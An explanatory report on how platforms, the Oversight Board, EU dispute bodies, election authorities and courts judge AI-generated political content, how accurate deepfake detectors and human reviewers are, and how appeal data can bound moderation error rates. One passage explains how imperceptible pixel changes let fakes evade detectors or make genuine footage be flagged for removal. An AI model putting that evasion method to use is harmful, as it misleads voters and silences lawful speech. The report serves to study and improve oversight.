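# Accountability of the Bodies That Judge AI-Generated Political Content

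## Who judges AI-generated political content, and what does it mean to hold them to account?

Synthetic political content is AI-made or AI-altered video, images, audio or text about candidates, officials, parties or public issues. Its best-known form is the deepfake, a realistic fake of a real person saying or doing something they did not. Platforms, appeal bodies, election authorities and courts now decide whether such content breaks a rule and what to do if it does. Any institution that makes these decisions is an adjudicating body. Its mistakes can silence lawful speech or leave a deception uncorrected until after the vote.

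In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a fake video in which a Labour councillor in Scotland seemed to say that refugees were welcome even if they committed rape. The councillor and another user reported the video and then appealed, but nobody at Meta, Facebook's owner, looked at it. Ten months later the Oversight Board, a panel that Meta set up to review its decisions, ordered the company to take the video down in its decision *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*.

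Meta's automated system had ranked the reports too low for human review. Its staff examined the video only after the Board raised the case, and found no violation and no need for an AI label. The lapse came to light because one of the two users, not the councillor, took the matter to the Board.

### Who decides, and with what powers

Platforms make nearly all the decisions. Meta says it rules on millions of pieces of content each day (*Further asked questions*, a help page about the Oversight Board). Machine-learning systems flag suspect posts and sometimes act on them with no person involved, while outsourced moderators handle much of the rest. According to the research summarised in *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025), a typical moderator reviews hundreds of items a day, has seconds for each, and applies complex, often-changing policies from memory. A platform can label a post,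 cut its reach, remove it, stop payments for it or suspend the account behind it. If the user objects, an appeal team at the same company can review the decision.

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act governs how platforms do this. The 2022 regulation covers companies that connect people in the EU with content, goods or services, wherever those companies are based. It deals mostly with procedure and leaves other EU and national law to define illegal speech. Stricter rules apply to services with more than 45 million active users. The Council of the EU's *Digital Services Act* counted 23 platforms and two search engines above that threshold. National regulators called Digital Services Coordinators enforce the Act alongside the European Commission, which alone enforces the strictest duties of the largest platforms (European Commission, *Digital Services Act*, 2025).

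Two duties in the Act's final text, published by the Council of the EU, matter most for disputed posts. A platform that restricts a post or an account must send the user a statement of reasons that names the rule and discloses any use of automation. It must also run a free complaint system, open for at least six months after the decision, and cannot use software alone to decide complaints. The articles list removal, demotion, lost payments and suspension, but not a label that leaves a post fully visible, so it is unclear whether a user could demand reasons for an AI label or complain about a platform's refusal to add one.

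EU users can also take a dispute to a certified dispute settlement body, an independent organisation that reviews platform decisions. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine, including Italy's ADR Center, whose stated specialities include interference with elections. The body has 90 days to decide, or 180 if the dispute is highly complex. The platform must take part in good faith, but the decision binds neither side.

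The Oversight Board has more power but covers fewer platforms, namely Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Under its charter (Oversight Board, 2023), it can instruct Meta to remove or restore a post, or to reverse a designation such as the one that puts a warning screen over graphic violence. Meta must comply unless doing so could break the law. The Board chooses its own cases, and users can appeal to it only after exhausting Meta's own appeals process. Its policy recommendations are not binding, but Meta has promised to consider each one and respond publicly within 30 days.

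Election authorities get their powers from statute, so those powers differ by country. South Korea's law covers deepfakes explicitly. A December 2023 amendment, described in Asia Business Daily's *Eradicating Deepfake in Presidential Election*, bans making, distributing or posting deepfake videos in the 90 days before a vote. The National Election Commission can, without a court ruling, send a deletion request demanding that a platform or user take down a post. It can also warn people and file criminal complaints, as it did before the June 2026 local elections according to *Deepfakes, real votes*, but it cannot convict anyone. It can impose fines, and MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) records two, of 5 million won ($3,400) each.

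Courts have the widest powers but cannot choose which disputes people bring to them. *Delhi High Court orders removal of AAP's AI-generated posts* (Jha) reports that on 6 November 2026 a judge told platforms to immediately remove AI-made posts in which the Aam Aadmi Party had shown Delhi's chief minister, Rekha Gupta, as a liquor vendor. Platforms can still be slow to comply with a binding order. *Nitin Gadkari E20 Deepfakes* (Benwal, 2026) describes how the Bombay High Court had to repeat its direction in September that platforms take down deepfakes of a government minister, and tell X in particular to comply.

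| Body | What it can order | Whom that binds | Who can overrule it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Platform moderators and automated systems | Label, reduced reach, removal, loss of payments, account suspension or ban | The platform's users | The platform's appeal team |
| Platform appeal teams | Reversal or confirmation of the first decision | The platform's users | Courts; for Meta, also the Oversight Board |
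| EU dispute settlement bodies | Nothing: they issue a non-binding outcome | Nobody | Either side may decline the outcome or go to court |
| Oversight Board | Removal, restoration, change of a designation | Meta | A new panel, if most of the Board asks for one; the law |
| Election authority (South Korea) | Deletion requests, warnings, fines, criminal complaints | Those it fines; deletion depends on the platform's cooperation | Courts |
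| Courts | Removal orders, damages, criminal penalties | The parties and platforms under the order | Higher courts |

### Wrongful removals, missed violations and reversals

An adjudicating body can make a wrongful removal, taking down or penalising content that broke no rule, or miss a violation, leaving up content that did break one. Engineers call these errors false positives and false negatives. For a fixed level of skill, a platform can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other. If it sets its software to remove videos at 60 percent confidence instead of 90, it will remove more deepfakes but also more satire. Evelyn Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, starts from the premise that moderation at this scale always involves error. The open questions are how much error is reasonable and which kind a society would rather accept.

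Whether a decision counts as an error also depends on whose reading of the rule is used. The Oversight Board's majority thought the Scottish video accused refugees as a group of sexual crimes, so in its view Meta had missed a violation. A minority read the video as an attack on the politician's supposed views and wanted a higher bar for removing political speech. On that reading, the Board wrongly ordered the video's removal.

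The most common published measure is the reversal rate, the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer overturns. Readers can easily mistake it for an error rate. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 500 users appeal, and the reviewer overturns 200 of the removals. The reversal rate is 40 percent, but the share of all removals that were wrongful could be anywhere from 2 percent, if every unappealed removal was correct, to 97 percent, if every one was mistaken. None of these figures includes violations the platform missed.

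### What accountability requires

People use "accountability" for almost anything good that an institution might do. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European governance, Mark Bovens likened the word to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and defined it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

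Under Bovens's definition, publishing data is not enough to give an account, because no particular forum need examine it. Consulting people before making a rule does not count either, since an account concerns past conduct. Consequences must be possible, even if no one imposes them, because without that possibility the actor is only volunteering information. These consequences can be informal. An ombudsman, for example, usually cannot compel anyone but can still get redress through publicity or through a parliament that puts pressure on the minister.

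One institution can be a forum in one relationship and an actor in another. The Oversight Board is a forum for Meta, but asking who holds the Board to account means treating it as the actor. The same switch applies to every body in the table.

Under EU rules, a platform explains its first decision in a statement of reasons. Bovens accepts a superior as a forum, so a platform's appeal team qualifies, but the company is then judging itself. In the Scottish case even this internal accountability failed, because nobody read the appeal and so nobody questioned or judged the decision.

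An appeal team's decision can in turn go before a dispute settlement body, which does stand outside the company. But the platform faces no firm consequence there. It pays the body's fees when the user wins, and it must publish the share of outcomes it carried out. These are mild for a large company, though Bovens would count them as consequences.

The dispute settlement bodies have fairly complete accountability arrangements, at least on paper. Each reports yearly to the Digital Services Coordinator that certified it, giving the number of disputes, their outcomes and the average time taken. The coordinator can demand more information and can revoke the certificate. But the conditions for keeping a certificate concern independence, expertise, speed and fair procedure, with no limit on how often the body may be wrong. The coordinator also cannot correct individual bad outcomes.

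For the Oversight Board, the gap is deliberate. The Board publishes its reasons, often with the minority's view, but to the public at large. The trustees who oversee its budget may remove a member for breaching the code of conduct, but not over a content decision. A majority of members can send a panel's draft ruling to a new panel, which is a real but internal check. Meta funds the trust behind the Board and appoints the trustees, so any power to punish members for their rulings would be uncomfortably close to the company they judge. The drawback of this protection is that nobody outside the Board can make it answer for a poor ruling.

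Election authorities are weakest at explaining their decisions. Within the EU, an authority's order against illegal content must state its legal basis, its reasons and the available means of redress, and the platform must tell the user about it. South Korea's election commission makes thousands of deletion requests per election, and the totals do not explain any single request. Lawmakers do ask questions. Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Jung Heeyong* reports that the commission gave a National Assembly member figures on posts that stayed online despite its requests. Such figures do not show whether the requests were right, which a person whose post was deleted would want to know.

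Courts come closest to the full definition of accountability. A judge gives reasons, the losing side can challenge them, and a higher court can reverse the order. The judge faces no penalty for an honest mistake, for much the same reason as the Board's members. But a court can rule before it hears both sides. In the Delhi case the judge ruled *ex parte*, after hearing only the chief minister's side. In the same order, the judge held that the posts fell outside permissible satire and summoned the party to answer, so the party could contest the ruling only after the posts had been removed.

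### The available checks

Reformers have six main instruments for supplying whatever part is missing:

- On appeal, someone other than the first decider looks at the same content again and can change the result.
- In court review, a judge asks whether the body stayed within the law, and can quash a decision or order a new one.
- For a sampled audit, outsiders draw decisions at random, including ones nobody complained about, and judge each afresh to estimate how often the body errs.
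- Publication of records gives journalists, researchers and rival parties the raw material for criticism, provided it includes the decisions and the reasons as well as the totals.
- Rules on appointment and funding determine who can choose, pay and dismiss the deciders, and so who could lean on them.
- Through legislative scrutiny, elected members can demand figures and testimony from a public body and change its powers or budget, though those members are often interested parties themselves.

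Appeals and court review examine one decision at a time, while sampled audits examine many at once. Published records can support either kind of check.

### Single decisions and patterns of decisions

In a second article on that difference, *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) objects to treating moderation as a long series of small trials, a view that implies platforms become accountable by giving each user more rights of appeal. Douek calls the result "accountability theatre". Because of the volume and speed of online speech, moderation is closer to mass administration, and the most important choices come before any single case, when the company designs its tools, staffs its teams and orders its queues. Douek therefore argues that regulators should look at those choices.

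The Scottish video fits this argument. User reports about it went unread because of how Meta's system ranked them. The Board could order the video's removal, and did, but that order did not change the ranking. The Board could only recommend changes to the ranking, which Meta could decline.

Holding a body to account for a pattern of decisions takes a different sort of explanation, based on rates and samples. The Digital Services Act requires some of this. Platforms must report each year how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed, with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. Europe Direct's *Digital Services Act questions and answers*, written when the law was still a proposal, also describes independent audits of how the largest platforms manage risk. Meta reports less outside those duties. In October 2026 the co-chairs of the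 Oversight Board (2026) criticised the company for removing the Instagram account of the "No Kings" protest movement before the US midterms and for restricting the ad accounts of Brazil's President Lula during an election. Neither dispute was about synthetic content, but the co-chairs' broader complaint applies to it as well. They objected that Meta publicises activity, such as the number of accounts it has removed, but has no public metrics for how well its election enforcement works or where it fails. The Board had asked for such metrics after Brazil's 2022 election.

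Individual review is still necessary, despite Douek's strong case against relying on it. A low overall error rate does not help a candidate whose genuine video is removed two days before polling. Measuring that rate also depends on individual judgements, since someone has to decide whether the platform was right about each item in the sample.

Averages can also hide the errors that matter most in politics. If a platform wrongly removes 2 percent of all political posts, and three quarters of the posts come from one party and the rest from its rival, it could be wrongly removing 1 percent of the first party's posts and 5 percent of the rival's. Someone would have to break the sample down by party to see whether the error rates differed.

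## Where do these judgments go wrong?

A ruling on a political video usually depends on whether the video is synthetic, misleading, satirical, material to an election, and covered by the rule. A wrong answer to any one of these five questions can lead to a wrongful removal or a missed violation, even if the other four answers are right. Detection software helps only with the question of whether the video is synthetic.

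### What software cannot settle

A perfect detector would flag every AI-altered picture, but a moderator would still have to work out which ones deceive people about what happened. In August 2026 an X user posted a sharp photo of Christine Grady, the wife of the former US health official Anthony Fauci, making an obscene gesture at a photographer. Payne (2026), in *AI-Enhanced Photo Shows Moment When Fauci's Wife Flipped The Bird At Photographer*, found that the gesture was real and that someone had used AI to clear raindrops and reflections from the car window in a genuine picture. The picture that people shared in January of Alex Pretti, a Minneapolis man whom immigration agents had pinned down, was deceptive. Briceño (2026), in *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun*, reported that AI had been used to replace the phone in his hand with a gun.

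Plenty of deception also involves no AI. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on political images and videos from social media in *Fit for Purpose?* and repeatedly found hybrids, such as real war footage with a caption that placed it somewhere else, or an authentic news report that showed a deepfake. A detector can correctly identify the war footage as genuine while the caption still misleads people. People who agree that a video is fake can also disagree about its message, as the Oversight Board's members did over the Scottish councillor.

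Lin and colleagues told their labellers to generally treat memes and cartoons as "fake", which is reasonable in a test of detection. But a platform that treated "fake" as a rule violation would take down a lot of lawful satire.

A joke can also become deceptive without anyone changing the file. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) describes an AI-made recording from Sudan's civil war in which the leader of the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, seemed to conspire with civilian politicians. It was one of several that members of the public made as sarcasm or to raise awareness, and it had been openly identified as AI-generated. Other people and national television later shared it as authentic. A moderator could therefore have been right both to clear the original post and to act against the later copies.

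Whether an item is material to an election depends on facts outside it. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Australian PM Collapsing, Falling Face First Into The Ground* (2026) covers a fake clip of Anthony Albanese falling over on arrival in Fiji. How much such a clip matters to voters depends on how near the vote is, how many of them see it and whether his health is already an issue. Researchers can avoid the question by using a broad definition. The collection that Lin and colleagues used accepts any item that shows a political figure or was posted by a politician, but an election rule that broad would cover most political speech.

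Finally, the rule itself may leave enforcers with fewer judgements to get wrong. South Korea's interior minister said in April 2026 that campaigning with AI was illegal whether or not the content was labelled, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of the Election, Fake News Using AI Will Be Severely Punished* (2026). On that reading, a candidate's openly labelled AI video breaks the law in the 90 days before a vote even if it fools nobody. Enforcers' decisions then depend almost entirely on whether the content counts as AI-made.

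Whether an image counts as AI-generated can be unclear when AI has only edited it. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026), an audit for the news-rating company NewsGuard, tested five commercial detectors on 15 authentic photos connected with the Iran war, after asking AI tools to improve the lighting and blur the background. The detectors labeled between 27 and 93 percent of the retouched photos as AI-generated, depending on the tool. The vendors do not state how much editing triggers that result, so an authority that uses one of these tools relies on a definition of "AI-generated" that it has not seen.

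### How well the tools work outside the laboratory

Most detectors get their published scores on material that researchers made for testing. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious on social media and a free checking site during 2024. They compared detectors mainly by AUC, the probability that a tool scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine item, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Open-source detectors that had scored 0.87 or more on their original tests scored between 0.43 and 0.63 on this material.

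The best commercial tools did better, with 78 percent accuracy on video, 82 percent on images and 89 percent on audio. The audio figure is probably too high, because the labellers partly relied on commercial detectors when they could not trace a recording's source. Almost everything the image tool flagged was fake, but it missed 29 percent of the fakes. Background music and text over images, both common in campaign material, caused problems for the open-source models. Music made them miss more fake audio, and text lowered their accuracy on images.

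In September 2025, Lin and colleagues tested detection tools on 232 images and 173 videos, mostly from US politics. The most accurate commercial tool on images, Reality Defender, was right 93.5 percent of the time. On video, the three commercial tools were right 77, 75 and 45 percent of the time, and the least accurate, Hive Moderation, missed 66 percent of the fakes. More than four fifths of the items were fake, so a program that labeled everything fake would have been right on 86 percent of the images and 82 percent of the videos. It would have beaten all three commercial tools on video despite mislabeling every genuine clip.

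Researchers disagree about how much ordinary loss of quality affects detectors. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a benchmark in which simple changes to image quality defeated most open-source detectors. Lin and colleagues found that extra blurring or compression made little difference, possibly because social networks had already compressed the material they tested.

Newer generators have made synthetic video harder to detect. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) matched 271 real clips of one person speaking with 2,420 synthetic ones from seven recent video models. Nine published detectors scored AUCs between 0.44 and 0.70, down from between 0.76 and 0.94 on an earlier collection. All nine were trained on a dataset from 2019, so the result is better evidence of how quickly detectors become outdated than of how well the best current products perform.

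The most useful figures on wrongful removals come from *CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026), which tested published detectors on 10,800 generated clips of invented politicians and 2,632 real clips, mainly from government channels and protests. The detectors scored AUCs of 0.45 to 0.78. Developers had used their training data to set thresholds that would flag 5 percent of genuine video, but the detectors flagged 10.6 to 15.1 percent of the real political footage. A threshold that suits video in general can therefore flag two to three times as much genuine political footage as intended.

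Opponents can push those rates much higher. When Cakiroglu and colleagues changed each pixel by at most one step on a 256-step scale, which is hard to see, nearly every fake escaped the detectors that lacked special defences. The same kind of change to genuine clips made four detectors flag nearly all of them as fake. Somebody who wants a rival's real speech taken down could repost an altered copy and report it. The team's own detector, trained against such attacks, did far better. With changes of up to two steps, its false alarms on genuine clips rose from 8 to 14 percent, but it still missed a third of the fakes.

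The NewsGuard audit found a similar trade-off in commercial products, though its sample was very small. Blachez and colleagues ran 15 authentic news photos through the cheapest version of each of the five tools, and 10 of the 75 results were wrong. ScamAI called six of the photos AI-generated. Hive and Sightengine made no such mistakes, but they were the worst at catching pictures that the auditors had altered to change their meaning. Sightengine caught five of the 15 altered pictures.

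### How well people do

The usual safeguard is to have a person review what the software flags. In the study by Shykula and colleagues, people recognised 52.6 percent of the fakes, barely better than chance, and 76 percent of the real clips. The clips lasted five seconds and had no sound, so viewers had little evidence to judge from. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), people did better, identifying 72 percent of deepfakes and 79 percent of real videos across 780 judgements. They were as confident about the deepfakes as about the real videos, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to which decisions need a second look. Short training does not change much either, according to research reviewed in *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026).

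The seven specialists who labelled *Deepfake-Eval-2024* took time to search for each item's original source, compare versions and read fact-checks, and their verdicts usually matched their team leader's. When the leader rechecked a tenth of the material, the verdicts differed on 6.6 percent of videos, 7.9 percent of audio files and 9 percent of images. Most of these differences were between a firm answer and "unknown". One verdict was "real" and the other "fake" for at most 2.1 percent of any media type.

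Chandra and colleagues infer from this that expert analysts are right at least 90 percent of the time. This estimate rests on agreement, and two people can share a mistake. The final collection also leaves out everything the team could not decide. Still, the method explains much of the gap between these labellers and ordinary viewers. The labellers checked where an item came from as well as how it looked, which a moderator with a few seconds per post cannot do.

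### Why a good tool can flag mostly innocent posts

Even a tool that is right most of the time can be wrong about most of what it flags. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 posts break the rule, and the tool catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. That would be a very good result on the political video in the tests above. The tool would flag 4,500 posts that break the rule and 4,750 that don't, so 51 percent of the flagged posts would be flagged wrongly.

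Now keep the tool the same and vary how common violations are:

| Share of the 100,000 posts that break the rule | Violations flagged | Innocent posts flagged | Innocent share of all flagged posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 98% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 85% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 4,750 | 51% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 33% |
| 20% | 18,000 | 4,000 | 18% |
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 5% |

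Over the first four rows, the number of innocent posts flagged barely changes, while the number of real violations flagged changes much more. With these error rates, most flagged posts are innocent whenever fewer than about 5.3 percent of all posts break the rule. The same tool could therefore be tolerable on a queue of user reports, where violations may be common, but do a lot of damage if a platform used it to scan every upload.

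If 5 percent of posts break the rule and a tool catches 90 percent of them, a false-alarm rate between 10.6 and 15.1 percent, like those in *CivicBench*, means that 69 to 76 percent of flagged posts are innocent. For that share to fall to 10 percent, the tool could wrongly flag only about 0.5 percent of innocent posts.

Human review removes some of these errors and adds others. If every violation in the example is a fake, every innocent post is genuine, and reviewers do as well as the viewers in *DF26* regardless of the software's score, they would clear 3,610 of the 4,750 innocent posts and wrongly confirm the other 1,140. They would also release 2,133 of the 4,500 flagged fakes. Together with the 500 that the tool missed, this would leave more than half of all violations online. Trained reviewers who trace sources should do much better, but they would have to do this for all 9,250 flagged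 posts.

A perfect detector would not solve the problem, because it detects AI use, not violations. Suppose that, besides the 5,000 violations, another 10,000 of the posts are harmless AI content, such as parody or retouched photos. The detector would flag all 15,000, and two thirds of them would not be violations.

South Korea used a detector built by its interior ministry and National Forensic Service in the local elections of 3 June 2026. Ahn (2026), in *Over 10,000 ‘AI·deepfake illegal election materials’ proliferated during the presidential election*, quotes the ministry as saying that the detector was about 92 percent accurate in validation. The announcement didn't describe the test set or give the false-alarm and miss rates, the error rates that matter to someone whose video the tool flags.

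The omission leaves the tool's error rates unclear. If the test used equal numbers of real and fake items, 92 percent accuracy could mean that the tool never flags a genuine item but misses 16 percent of fakes, or that it catches every fake but wrongly flags 16 percent of genuine items. Among the 95,000 innocent posts in the example, the first tool would raise no false alarms and the second would raise 15,200. If the test set was mostly fake, the figure would be even less informative about genuine footage. Asia Business Daily reported that the justice minister nevertheless said the program could verify deepfakes immediately, after which the election commission, police and prosecutors could act and remove the content.

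### Genuine footage dismissed as fake

A body can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real recording as AI-made. Politicians have a reason to encourage this mistake, because they can benefit from falsely calling true evidence fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the "liar's dividend".

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians benefit from calling true stories fake, in five experiments with over 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal involving a politician. Some then saw a made-up reply in which the politician called the story misinformation or a deepfake. One version claimed that nobody can know what is true any more, and another blamed political opponents.

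The lie worked against written reports, raising support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations when the politician stressed uncertainty and by 0.21 when the politician blamed opponents. In the first experiment, 44 percent of those who saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who saw one. The lie also did better than silence or an apology. It did at least as well as a plain denial, which suggests that much of the gain may come from simply denying the story.

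Such replies mostly failed against video. Only one of four tests showed a gain. It was for the reply that blamed opponents, in an experiment run just after the US elections of November 2022. Schiff and colleagues suggest heightened partisanship and growing awareness of deepfakes as possible explanations. By then, 8 percent of participants had not heard of deepfakes, down from 22 percent in early 2021.

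The finding that video resists denial is therefore about four years old, and its basis may be eroding. Mohamed's Sudanese study shows how this could happen. In 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol dismissed a leaked recording as AI-generated, although investigators found it authentic. Among 105 of the most-liked comments on the denial, 91 percent expressed distrust and 2 percent believed the denial. Many commenters argued that AI could not yet imitate inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices. That argument was fair in 2023 but would be weaker against a denial in 2026. Liked comments are a poor sample of public opinion.

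*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as a calculation much like the one behind the table. When a genuine recording passes a detector, how much a voter should still doubt it depends on the tool's error rates and on how common the voter believes fakes to be. If the tool catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine recordings, a voter who thinks one recording in 20 is fake should keep about half a percent of doubt. If the voter thinks half of all recordings are fake, and the tool misses half of the fakes, the remaining doubt is 34 percent. Bad detectors and exaggerated claims about the number of fakes therefore both help a lying politician. If most authentic recordings came to carry a digital signature, a politician could no longer plausibly deny the signed ones, but suspicion would grow of the rest, which would probably include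 leaked recordings.

Detector results can themselves become false evidence. During the Iran war, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video of himself in a café to refute rumours of his death. Users ran it through Hive, got a 96.9 percent probability of AI, and circulated the result as proof that he had been killed. Comparison with other footage from the café confirmed that the video was authentic, and Blachez and colleagues think a filter or light edit probably caused the error. A detector gave the fake Albanese clip a similar score, 98.8 percent. In that case, Lead Stories also had news footage of the real arrival in Fiji, in which Albanese did not fall, and that footage is much stronger evidence than the score.

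In July 2026, social media users similarly claimed that a photo from US senator Mitch McConnell's office, released during speculation about his health, was AI-generated. Forensic experts found no sign of AI generation, according to *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release* (McCullough, 2026). Users had pointed to garbled text on a newspaper in the picture. *FAKE Garbled Newspaper Text Does NOT Appear* (Thompson, 2026) traced that text to a fake close-up in which AI had invented the lettering. The newspaper in the real photo was out of focus.

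Officials and platforms have made this mistake too. Cakiroglu and colleagues note that in 2025 the US president dismissed a White House video as AI-made, although his staff had already confirmed that it was genuine. The best-documented error by a body with power over posts is one Meta made in 2024. After the assassination attempt on Donald Trump, fact-checkers correctly flagged a photo doctored to show Secret Service agents smiling. Meta's automated systems then copied their label to the genuine photo, which looked almost the same. The Blaze, a conservative US outlet, quoted a Meta spokesperson who called this an error and apologised.

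A false claim that something is fake can be useful even if it eventually fails. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) argues that an accused person at the International Criminal Court can gain a procedural advantage by alleging that a video is AI-made, whether or not the judges accept the claim. In an election campaign, such a claim only has to last until the vote. Before the June 2026 by-election in Makerfield, England, a photo appeared to show people with Reform UK election material beside a man whose banner compared Labour unfavourably with the sex abuser Jimmy Savile. Lee Anderson, a Reform MP, called it fake and shared a different picture as the original. Full Fact's *Row over 'Jimmy Savile' banner images in Makerfield by-election* (2026) quotes a forensic expert who said Anderson's version was the AI-altered one. There was no evidence that the first photo was fake,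 and a councillor who appeared in it apologised. Anderson's post disappeared within hours, but when Full Fact published its findings on 19 June, in the week of the vote, many other posts still presented the altered picture as real.

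## What error rates can be established from appeals, audits and published records?

Tests of detectors and reviewers use items whose correct answers are already known. They don't measure how often a platform, election authority or court is wrong about the real political posts it rules on, because that also depends on which posts reach it, how it interprets the rule and whether anyone reviews its decisions. Appeals are the largest source of evidence on these errors, but they are also the easiest to misread.

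### What appeals leave out

The largest totals come from the EU. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users there contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems in about two years, and the platforms reversed 30 percent of them, or almost 50 million. This doesn't mean that 30 percent of all moderation decisions are wrong, because the contested decisions were not a random sample.

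Users appeal only if they notice a restriction, think it worth contesting and expect some chance of winning. A campaign with a press officer will probably appeal within an hour of losing a video, while somebody who posted a parody of a minister may not bother. Other people appeal against removals they know were right, since they lose nothing by trying.

The Oversight Board picks its own cases, so the share in which it overrules Meta depends heavily on which ones it picks. The EU's dispute settlement bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52 percent of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025, but that figure covers only disputes that users chose to bring to them.

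The Commission's announcement also gives no total for all decisions, appealed or not. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, counted 630 million statements of reasons from eight large social media platforms in the second half of 2025. Most of Facebook's and Instagram's concerned accounts, and nearly all of Pinterest's concerned pins. Even if someone could calculate an average error rate across all these decisions, it would reveal little about political deepfakes.

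TikTok has misread its own figures in the opposite direction. In an April 2026 response to an article about mass-reporting services, TikTok (2026) cited as evidence of its accuracy that it had restored fewer than 5 percent of the videos it removed worldwide between October and December 2025. That figure counts a wrongful removal as correct if the video's owner never appealed. The restored share is therefore closer to a minimum error rate than to the actual one.

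### What a minimum can prove

A minimum becomes useful once there is a promise to compare it with. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), by Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, sets out a method based on this idea. All three work for Meta, one of the companies the method would test. The paper is purely theoretical and does not apply the method to any data, so it contains no findings about any platform. Its argument is short enough for a reader to check.

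Successful appeals give a minimum error rate for any set of removals, such as all those made under one rule, in one language and country, during one month. If a platform made D removals and later reversed R of them on appeal, it now considers those R removals wrong, so the error rate was at least R/D. This minimum holds no matter who appealed. If only the angriest users did, R will be small and the true rate could be much higher.

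Some reversals are not real admissions of error. A platform may restore a post out of goodwill, because its policy changed, or because the second reviewer made a mistake. If e is the share of reversals like these, the real admissions number (1 − e)R. Now suppose the platform declared in advance an error budget b, the share of wrongful removals it would tolerate. It missed its target if

(1 − e)R/D > b.

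Agarwal and colleagues imagine a platform with 1,000,000 removals, 47,000 reversals and an error budget of 3 percent, which allows 30,000 wrongful removals. If every reversal admits an error, the platform's error rate is at least 4.7 percent. The platform could have met its target only if at least 17,000 of the reversals, or 36.2 percent, were not admissions of error. That percentage is the break-even value of e. If a platform publishes it, readers can judge whether the platform is likely to be mistaken about more than a third of the appeals it grants.

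The test also works before all the appeals are in, because the count of reversals can only grow. In the example, the platform has exceeded its budget once 64 percent of the eventual reversals have arrived. If the eventual total were 150,000, it would exceed the budget after 20 percent. EU users have at least six months to complain, so the test could reveal a very bad month of enforcement long before that period ends.

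However, the reversals counted must be reversals of the removals counted. A platform that divides its March reversals by its March removals does not meet this condition, because some of those reversals undo removals from February. The log of restored posts may also mix successful appeals with mass restorations after a software fault. Agarwal and colleagues think this kind of mismatch is the most likely explanation for an apparent breach, and the first one to rule out.

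The second reviewer must also have decided the same question on the same evidence. This is a problem for deepfakes because the test excludes cases where a candidate wins an appeal by submitting the original recording, which is new evidence. The candidate still lost the video for as long as the appeal took.

Finally, "wrong" here means wrong by the platform's own reading of its rules. If the software, the moderators and the appeal team all misread a kind of satire in the same way, the platform will reverse few of those removals and the test will miss the errors.

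The same reasoning limits the share of violations a platform can have caught. Let T be the number of correct removals and C the number of confirmed misses, meaning posts that the platform first left up and then removed after a user's report, on the same evidence and under the same rule. The platform caught at most T/(T + C) of all violations. Agarwal and colleagues give their imaginary platform 140,000 confirmed misses. At most 953,000 of its million removals were correct, so it caught at most 953,000 of 1,093,000 violations, or 87.2 percent, which would break a promise to catch 95 percent. Even if all million removals were correct, the limit would rise only to 87.7 percent. Some of the 140,000 may not be real misses, so C needs a discount like the one for e.

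This ceiling is easier to get wrong than the minimum. Platforms run several removal systems, and T has to include correct removals by all of them. If T leaves some out, the ceiling is too low and the platform looks worse than it is. The ceiling also depends on the platform reading its reports. Nobody read the first reports about the fake video of the Scottish councillor, so they could not have added to C.

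### Why few reversals prove nothing

Very few reversals may mean that a platform moderates very well or that its users have given up on appeals. TikTok's *Report March 2026* (2026), filed under the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation, contains an extreme case. In the second half of 2025, the company removed 2,209 ads in the European Economic Area under its misinformation rules, one of which covers election misinformation, and recorded no appeals in any country. Without appeals there can be no reversals, so TikTok would pass the test against any budget. All 2,209 removals may have been right, or advertisers may have found it quicker to upload another ad.

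A platform can also deliberately keep the test from detecting a problem by rejecting valid appeals. Suppose the appeal team in the example rejects half of the 47,000 appeals that it would otherwise have granted. The conceded share falls to 2.35 percent, within the 3 percent budget, and 23,500 more people are left with a wrongful removal. Agarwal and colleagues raise this problem themselves and argue that nobody should treat a fall in reversals as an improvement until the platform has explained it.

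Restricting the right to appeal has the same effect. If users can appeal only 2 percent of removals, reversals can never exceed a 3 percent budget, however bad the decisions are. Agarwal and colleagues therefore want platforms to publish how many decisions were open to appeal, and to call a result "uninformative" where the test could never have detected a breach. A platform with a laxer budget would have to report more of its decisions that way.

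They also warn against using the test as evidence of fairness between groups. If one party's supporters distrust the platform and rarely appeal, R will omit most wrongful removals of their posts.

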